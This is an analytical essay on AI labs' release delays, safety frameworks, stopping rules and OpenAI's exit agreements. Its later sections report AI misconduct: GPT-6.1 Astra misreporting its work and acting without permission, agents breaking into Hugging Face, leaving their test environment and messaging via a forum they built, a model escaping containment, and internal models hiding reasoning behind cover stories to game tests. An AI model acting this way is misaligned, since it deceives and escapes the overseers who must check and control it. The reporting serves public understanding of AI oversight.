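Gebru's group was concerned with harm that AI was already doing, and Microsoft's team with products about to reach customers, so neither dispute was mainly about extinction. But both groups depended on managers who also wanted the products, and both had their best chance of influence before a launch, when delay was most expensive.

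### Lost influence or a reorganization

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) argued that Superalignment's closure showed OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He thought it implausible that the team had simply become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He also thought OpenAI was arguably the best place to work on alignment, so people who cared about it would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned the subject.

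Leike's move to Anthropic weakens that last step. He could continue almost the same research at another company with frontier models, so to leave, he only had to believe that Anthropic would support it better. Salib's argument about obsolescence is stronger, because OpenAI had called the problem unsolved ten months earlier and nobody there had announced a solution since.

OpenAI said it had moved the safety researchers into its broader research organization so they were no longer isolated. Several safety experts told The Information that separating them from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set the two groups against each other. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may notice a problem sooner and have a better chance of getting it fixed, but may also report to a manager whose success depends on the launch. The Information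 noted that the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power, and that he and three other directors made up the new safety committee.

Records inside the company could help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If safety staff lost influence | If the work spread across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Long-term safety researchers leave faster than similar colleagues, and the company doesn't replace them | They leave at ordinary rates, and the total time spent on the work holds steady or rises |
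| Compute | Safety projects get less in total, and managers refuse their requests more often than other teams' | The total across all teams holds steady or rises after May 2024 |
| Releases | Executives usually overrule requests for delay | Safety staff still delay launches, sometimes at real cost |

The limited public evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. OpenAI still tests its current models, and those tests sometimes stop a launch. The long-term research that Superalignment existed to do seems to have suffered more. Tech Brew reported that when *The New Yorker* asked to speak to people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply was odd, since OpenAI had once promised the subject a fifth of its compute, but one representative's remark can't establish what hundreds of researchers are doing.

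OpenAI could publish compute totals for safety research without revealing how its models work, though it would need to explain which projects it counted. Release records would show more about the safety team's influence, since a well-funded team may still have no say over a launch. The most useful record would list each time safety staff asked for more time, how much they asked for and how much they got.

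## Holding back a finished model

Executives can sometimes give safety staff more time before a launch without denying the build-now side much of what it wants. The training run is over, the researchers have their model, and the company can still use it internally. Only outsiders have to wait. Companies have held models back in this way because of quite different dangers:

| Model | Stated danger | Who held it back | For how long |
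|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI | Nine months, in steps |
| Meena, later LaMDA | Unsafe or biased replies | Google's executives | About three years, until Google launched Bard |
| The first Claude | Speeding up the race | Anthropic | About a year |
| Claude Mythos | Its skill at finding security flaws | Anthropic | Security partners got access first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceiving users and acting without permission | OpenAI | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later |

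### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, the training code and the data. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the seven people who wrote the announcement. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

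OpenAI then released four sizes of the model, measured in parameters:

- February: 124 million
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

OpenAI used the time between releases to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last step doubled the model's size but added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

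Other findings were less reassuring. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their own ideology. GPT-2's output was also hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

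OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it couldn't know about every threat.

Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's example and held back the largest versions of their similar models. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. By November other developers had released models bigger than GPT-2. The last few months of waiting therefore can't have protected the public much, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

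From the start, many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Hugh Zhang, an editor at an AI magazine, argued this in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which hurt people whether or not they know about them, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everyone has heard of them. He therefore thought OpenAI should have made GPT-2 as widely known as possible, though he would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. He also found the sample text, which included a description of unicorns with four horns, too incoherent for a criminal to use directly. Zhang later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong samples and that the model's unselected writing was much closer to OpenAI's chosen examples than he had thought.

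Zhang's argument works better for fake news than for spam. A spammer needs to fool only a few recipients, so public awareness of spam doesn't remove the incentive to send more. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media. The digital rights group EFF left open whether the decision was right, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that others suspected the decision was a publicity stunt.

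The danger looks small in hindsight. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. It also quotes Clark, who looked back at the decision and compared it to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. The smaller versions had been public since February 2019 without any known misuse, so it seems more likely that GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm than that the delay prevented harm.

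In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and said the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected publicly. He said that none of the caution rested on that expectation, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and learned from each one, just as it now recommended. He feared that the company was creating a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

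The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage, since it discusses spam and fake news and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. But it also presents the decision as an experiment that could help the field decide what to publish in future, so OpenAI is right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal.

### Google's chatbots

In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena. Google scored chatbots on how often their replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79%, a leading rival 56%, and people 86%, according to MIT Technology Review. Google said it wouldn't offer a public demonstration until it had checked the model for safety and bias. It was still considering whether to share the model itself, 9to5Google (2020) reported.

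Daniel De Freitas started the chatbot Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined him, and the team renamed it LaMDA. The developers wanted at least a limited release, like GPT-2's. According to a former product manager, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (Fox Business, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, republishing an early 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation).

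The executives also had commercial reasons to be careful. In 2016 users had provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into supporting Hitler, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. Current and former Google employees said executives worried about similar damage to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Those at Google who wanted to wait may therefore have been protecting the business at least as much as the public. A Google spokesman instead cited the big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day.

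De Freitas and Shazeer kept trying to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google allowed experiments but no public demonstration. When the two men prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which launched its own chatbots the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

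Amodei's group had left OpenAI partly because it distrusted the people in charge of a technology it considered dangerous. At Google, holding back LaMDA drove out its two best-known advocates, who had most wanted to release it and left to build something similar elsewhere. Their departure may have made it easier for Google to go on waiting, since fewer people were left to argue for a launch. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 and again decided against it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said this was because his claim that LaMDA was sentient had caused controversy inside the company.

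After ChatGPT came out, Google became much less willing to wait. In February 2023, it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Google said people were so excited about the technology that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The first previews of both companies' chatbots contained factual errors. Google also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but the timing suggests it announced Bard more because of competition than because the chatbot had finally passed a test.

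In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back. According to IBTimes' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who helped arrange his return, said the company had been too timid about releasing AI and now planned to launch it as soon as possible. NBC Chicago reported that De Freitas and some of Character.AI's researchers also joined Google DeepMind. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reported that Shazeer, by then a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI.

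Google avoided a scandal like Tay's for three years, and Microsoft's early trouble with Bing, which sometimes gave unhinged answers, suggests that avoiding one had some value. But the public didn't have to wait for Google, because OpenAI released ChatGPT first, using models built on Google's own transformer design.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. The company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained a year later in *Core views*. It mainly worried that publicly demonstrating a very capable model would encourage other developers to move faster. It began selling access in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

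The delay gave Anthropic's researchers about a year with the model before they had customers to look after. But it gave OpenAI the chance to release first, and millions of people came to associate AI with ChatGPT. Nobody can say how much money this cost Anthropic. OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT, so it's far from certain that an earlier Claude would have been as popular. Toner's paper "Decoding Intentions" praised the delay because Anthropic had given up something valuable to show restraint.

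Holding Claude back probably had only a modest effect on the race. If it had come out in mid-2022 and caused as much excitement as ChatGPT later did, the rush of investment might have started about half a year sooner. According to Karen Hao's reporting, rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot encouraged OpenAI's executives to release ChatGPT quickly. A company can seldom keep a withheld model secret, so a rival may rush to release first even if the company has no launch planned.

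Anthropic's reasoning also meant that its least patient competitor would determine when Claude was released, because wanting to avoid starting a race gives a company no reason to wait after another company has started one. Once ChatGPT was public, holding Claude back no longer did much to prevent a race, and Anthropic needed revenue to train its next model.

### Models held back in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos found thousands of zero-day flaws, security holes that the software's makers don't yet know about. An attacker could have used the same ability to break into computers. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI #16* that Anthropic restricted access to the model and worked with leading cybersecurity companies to patch the flaws.

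The case for waiting was stronger here than it had been for GPT-2, because a company can often fix a known software flaw in days, while nobody could teach the whole public to recognize fake text in nine months. The restricted release gave defenders a specific job to finish before attackers got the same tool. Its benefit depends on how many organizations installed the fixes and how soon another developer's model could find the same flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also restricted some of its models because of their hacking ability.

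OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that September had more to do with the model's behavior. The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

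Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The two are hard to separate because customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are there for a good reason.

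OpenAI could cancel this launch without falling far behind its competitors. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new models. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making its next models safer and expected them to be more capable too. After a delay of a few weeks, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked that model second overall that month, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

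The timing also suited OpenAI, which announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its products. Even so, the company gave up a planned product and named specific faults in it.

A week earlier OpenAI had gone further and paused the training of its most advanced models. Its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

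### Models that stay inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that by November 2026 many employees at the two companies doubted that their unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Mills spoke with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

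Their main worry was that the tests were becoming less reliable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the model's written reasoning, but Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A company would then have trouble knowing when it had waited long enough.

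The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what proportion of staff agree with them. But the sources' fears about unreliable tests resemble the faults OpenAI itself had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some people inside and outside AI companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Companies could still earn money by selling products for business, science or mathematics that rely on a model, without offering the model itself. This would reduce several dangers, since criminals couldn't simply buy access, competitors would have less to copy, and a spectacular launch wouldn't set off another round of investment, as ChatGPT's did.

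Withholding a finished model from release would not remove the dangers of having it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were unreleased models, so keeping them from the public did not protect Hugging Face. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the agents had left their test environment and communicated through a message forum they built while trying to get past the platform's defenses.

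Using an unreleased model internally can also speed up development of the next one, because the model can help write code and design AI experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would normally need 12 months to develop its next model, and that its newest model makes this work 50% faster. If the company withholds the new model from customers for six months but lets its researchers use it from the first day, the next one will be ready in eight months, four months sooner than it would have been without that help.

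The calculation leaves out some opposing effects. A withheld model earns less, so the company may have less to spend on training its successor. Safety researchers can also use the model, as Anthropic's did in 2022, and might learn enough to make the next one safer. The net effect depends on how the company divides its use of the model between safety work and building a stronger model, which outsiders can't see.

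Keeping a finished model from the public may satisfy people who want to wait because they worry about spam or hacking. But if the organization still uses the model to help build superintelligence, withholding its release does very little for people who worry about losing control of such a system.

In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which doesn't address internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with the critics that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

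Keeping models in-house would also make it harder for outsiders to check them. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to four outside research groups before the full release, and one of them showed how extremists could misuse it. A company that never intends to release a model has less reason to give outside researchers access, so its own employees may be the only people who know what the model can do.

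## Written rules for when to stop

By the time people argue about releasing a model, the company has already trained it and may be using it. Some laboratories have tried to settle in advance the earlier question of whether to keep building at all. The two sides agree on a test, a result that counts as dangerous, and what the company must do if a model gets that result. Until then, the company keeps building. The build-now side no longer has to defend every training run, and the waiting side gets a promise to stop from executives who don't yet know what they would lose by stopping. But those executives usually keep the power to interpret or change the promise.

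### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In an early promise of this kind, OpenAI said in its Charter of April 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It set no definite test for when the promise would apply and left the details to case-by-case agreements, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

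OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions. It came closest in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, but they seem to have done so because they needed new leadership in a crisis, not because they thought Anthropic was about to succeed.

The trigger is a forecast about a technology that nobody has defined precisely, so OpenAI's leaders can always reasonably say that the moment hasn't come. To step aside, they would also have to concede that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and in 2026 the obvious candidate was Anthropic. The leaders of both companies probably think their own project is the safer one. If so, neither would ever step aside for the other.

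### From a test result to a decision

Safety frameworks base the decision to stop on measurements instead of forecasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then protect against it during development too.

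A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when someone gives it only a general goal. The decision goes through several stages:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.
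2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper tests by experts.
3. The group reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends whether to go ahead.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

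OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how this testing worked for one model. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

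Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is harder. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defenses that might catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse, but the framework sets no pass mark. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking, but complains that without a stated level of assurance it isn't much of a commitment.

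The people who apply the rule also depend on the person it is meant to restrain. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, and can act without waiting for the group. He also has the final say over changes to the framework, unless the board steps in. It is also unclear how secure the testers' positions are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

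The required response also has a gap. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this would let work resume once OpenAI had written the safeguards down. The more sensible reading is that the safeguards must work, since OpenAI requires working safeguards during development elsewhere in the framework, but a company under time pressure might choose the literal reading.

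Some thresholds may also come too late. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI produces new generations of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in its example) for several months. The company could therefore build about three generations in the three months or so it might need to confirm the result. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but recognizing it would take more judgment.

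### The three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 relies less on fixed requirements and more on published arguments about risk.

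| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Strongest response | Delay development, but only in certain competitive situations | Halt development at Critical | Require a written safety case before release and, for some dangers, before wide internal use |
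| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The chief executive or someone he designates | Internal councils |
| Who else can intervene | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' behavior | The board, whose safety committee can review decisions | Google's management |

Of the three, OpenAI has the plainest written promise to halt development. The frameworks are partly voluntary, although Fortune (2026) reports that European law has required frontier developers to adopt one since August 2025. OpenAI says in a separate document about its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026) that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so it could presumably drop those without breaking the law.

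### Exceptions for careless rivals

All three companies have said their promises may depend on what competitors do. In October 2024 Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

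OpenAI followed in April with a rule that it may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

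Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That contrast slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI had tested models with their safeguards on, so a very capable model could have counted as medium risk if the safeguards worked. The new exception still loosens the policy, because staying more protective than a rival guarantees very little if the rival has almost no protection.

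The test of overall risk can also fail when several companies use it. Suppose ten developers each relax their safeguards, and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Each could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would add five percentage points.

### Anthropic stops promising to hold back alone

Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

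The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry call for strict protections, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that society's risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

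Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they do. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances if it saw fit.

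Defenders of the change can argue that it is more honest. If executives would never have stopped while a rival raced ahead, the old promise gave the public false reassurance. The policy now also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if its share of the total risk is small. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The policy's influence doesn't depend only on whether Anthropic stops. GovAI points out that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

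Critics can reply that the old promise mattered most in the situation Anthropic has now excluded, because a company with no close rival can wait without falling behind. CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, and competitors hide their unreleased models, so Anthropic may never have clear evidence that nobody is close. It admits in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. It also wrote that the problem it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

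The defenders are right that an honest statement is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. But Anthropic could have kept a more limited promise, such as Irving's proposal to stop for a fixed time and resume if nobody else stopped. Anthropic would have lost some of its lead without permanently leaving the field to careless developers.

### Whether OpenAI paused after a "Critical" rating

In August 2026, news spread that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement-learning run because Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Forkast, for example, dated that finding to August 7. OpenAI's own documents confirm the pause but give a different order of events:

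- After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training.
- On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.
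- On August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that its largest planned run was on hold. It still called the evidence about Astra "preliminary".
- On August 28 it restarted the run, while continuing to hold back some smaller experiments.
- On September 1 it announced that Astra was Critical, and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

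OpenAI therefore held back the run for at least ten days and restarted it before announcing a Critical rating. OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and its suspicions about Astra.

The framework probably still made a difference. It calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing development as the framework required. Without a threshold written in advance, OpenAI would have had less reason to announce a mere suspicion. But it's hard to separate the framework's effect from the effect of an embarrassing break-in.

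Some critics thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner. In July, after the break-in, Fortune reported that safety experts were concerned the company might already have passed its own red line. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the framework requires safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, not Critical, but outsiders couldn't check whether the same was true of the unreleased model involved. This is a weakness of any rule a company applies to itself.

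OpenAI also introduced a smaller stopping rule that August. When monitoring software flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, while most of the larger framework lets work continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. Even so, the slow manual shutdown that Robinson described suggests that a deadline for staff may not be enough.

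Later that year, OpenAI again paused or shelved work for reasons other than a threshold. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a second training pause, in September, to a model's escape from a restricted environment. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because the model was dishonest and took unauthorized actions. Neither problem is among the three dangers the 2025 framework sets thresholds for.

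### Learning or retreat

The companies have often changed their rules around the time when keeping them became harder:

| Date | Change | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between full tests from three months to six | It had finished its latest tests three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its exception for careless rivals | It said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create severe risks |
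| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Eight days later it released the first model under that standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to hold back alone | Two weeks earlier it had said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework | It had just found that it couldn't rule out a Critical model |

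Anthropic (2026) explains several of its changes in a public history of the policy. It says the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests, and that the few days' delay produced better ones. It also excluded sophisticated insiders because the danger it was guarding against came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model.

The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove the companies were retreating. Honest corrections would also tend to come late, because people learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. The kind of reason a company gives is a better clue. Anthropic's argument about insiders concerned how the harm would happen, so an expert could disprove it if it were wrong. Its argument in February 2026 was mostly about competitors. Even if that argument is correct, it gives no reason to think an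 unprotected model is less dangerous than Anthropic had believed.

Another useful check is whether a company ever makes a rule stricter to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 covered more of its training and used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. That looks more like learning. Anthropic's later changes were mixed. It gave the trust more control over outside reviews, but in July it went from guaranteeing an unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance to guaranteeing one to at least 200 employees.

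That July, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated AI research. AI tools might double the pace of research while other sources of progress decline, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. The reasoning is plausible, but it means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the strongest precautions.

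Companies could make changes to their stopping rules easier to judge by testing their next model under both the old and new wording and publishing any difference in the result. If the old rule would have stopped the model and the new one doesn't, the company would have to explain what it has learned about the danger.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. When it announced Astra's rating on September 1, 2026, it was still using the 2025 definition and didn't mention a finished revision. The existing framework has detailed security requirements for High models but none for Critical ones. If OpenAI writes requirements for Critical models, outsiders will be able to compare them with the protections Astra had when the largest run restarted.

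## What staff were allowed to say

When a company interprets its own stopping rules, outsiders usually learn about a doubtful decision only if an employee tells them. Two kinds of contract affect whether anyone will. A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, such as test results and security flaws, and is standard at technology companies. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals nothing secret. Many AI researchers also hold shares they can't yet sell, so a company can punish critics without going to court.

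### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI used all of these together. It paid employees partly in "units" of a holding company. A quarter of the units vested (became the employee's own) after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three, so someone who left after two years had earned half. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee, read alongside OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), show how the company could take those units back:

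1. A letter told the employee to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days in order to keep any vested units. Under the equity agreement, the units of anyone who didn't sign fell to zero.
2. The release had to be in a form that OpenAI accepted, and OpenAI's form did much more than settle legal claims. The employee also promised not to make disparaging statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. The promise covered its officers and directors too, and had no end date.
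3. The employee had to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Former staff therefore couldn't explain why they were silent.
4. The form became void after seven days. The equity agreement allowed 60, but someone who missed the shorter deadline would have needed OpenAI to supply another form.
5. If OpenAI could show that the employee had broken the agreement, it could recover the units and its legal costs. Disputes would go to an arbitrator instead of a jury.

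In return, the employee received only the units they had already earned. The release let them give information to government agencies, but in 2024 no American agency was responsible for holding back a dangerous but lawful model.

These terms may have affected the board crisis of November 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the equity clause dated from 2019. If so, former employees who had signed the papers would have risked their shares by publicly supporting the directors' complaints about Altman, though nobody knows how many wanted to.

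### What Altman said he knew

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement banned criticism for life, and that a former employee would break it just by acknowledging that it existed. Willison (2024) quoted the report the same day.

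Altman apologized a day later. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes what he wrote about the clause on cancelling equity: "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper then published the documents. Altman had signed the 2023 equity agreement as chief executive, and the clause that reduced units to zero is on page 51. Kwon had signed the exit letter. Gizmodo noted that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement.

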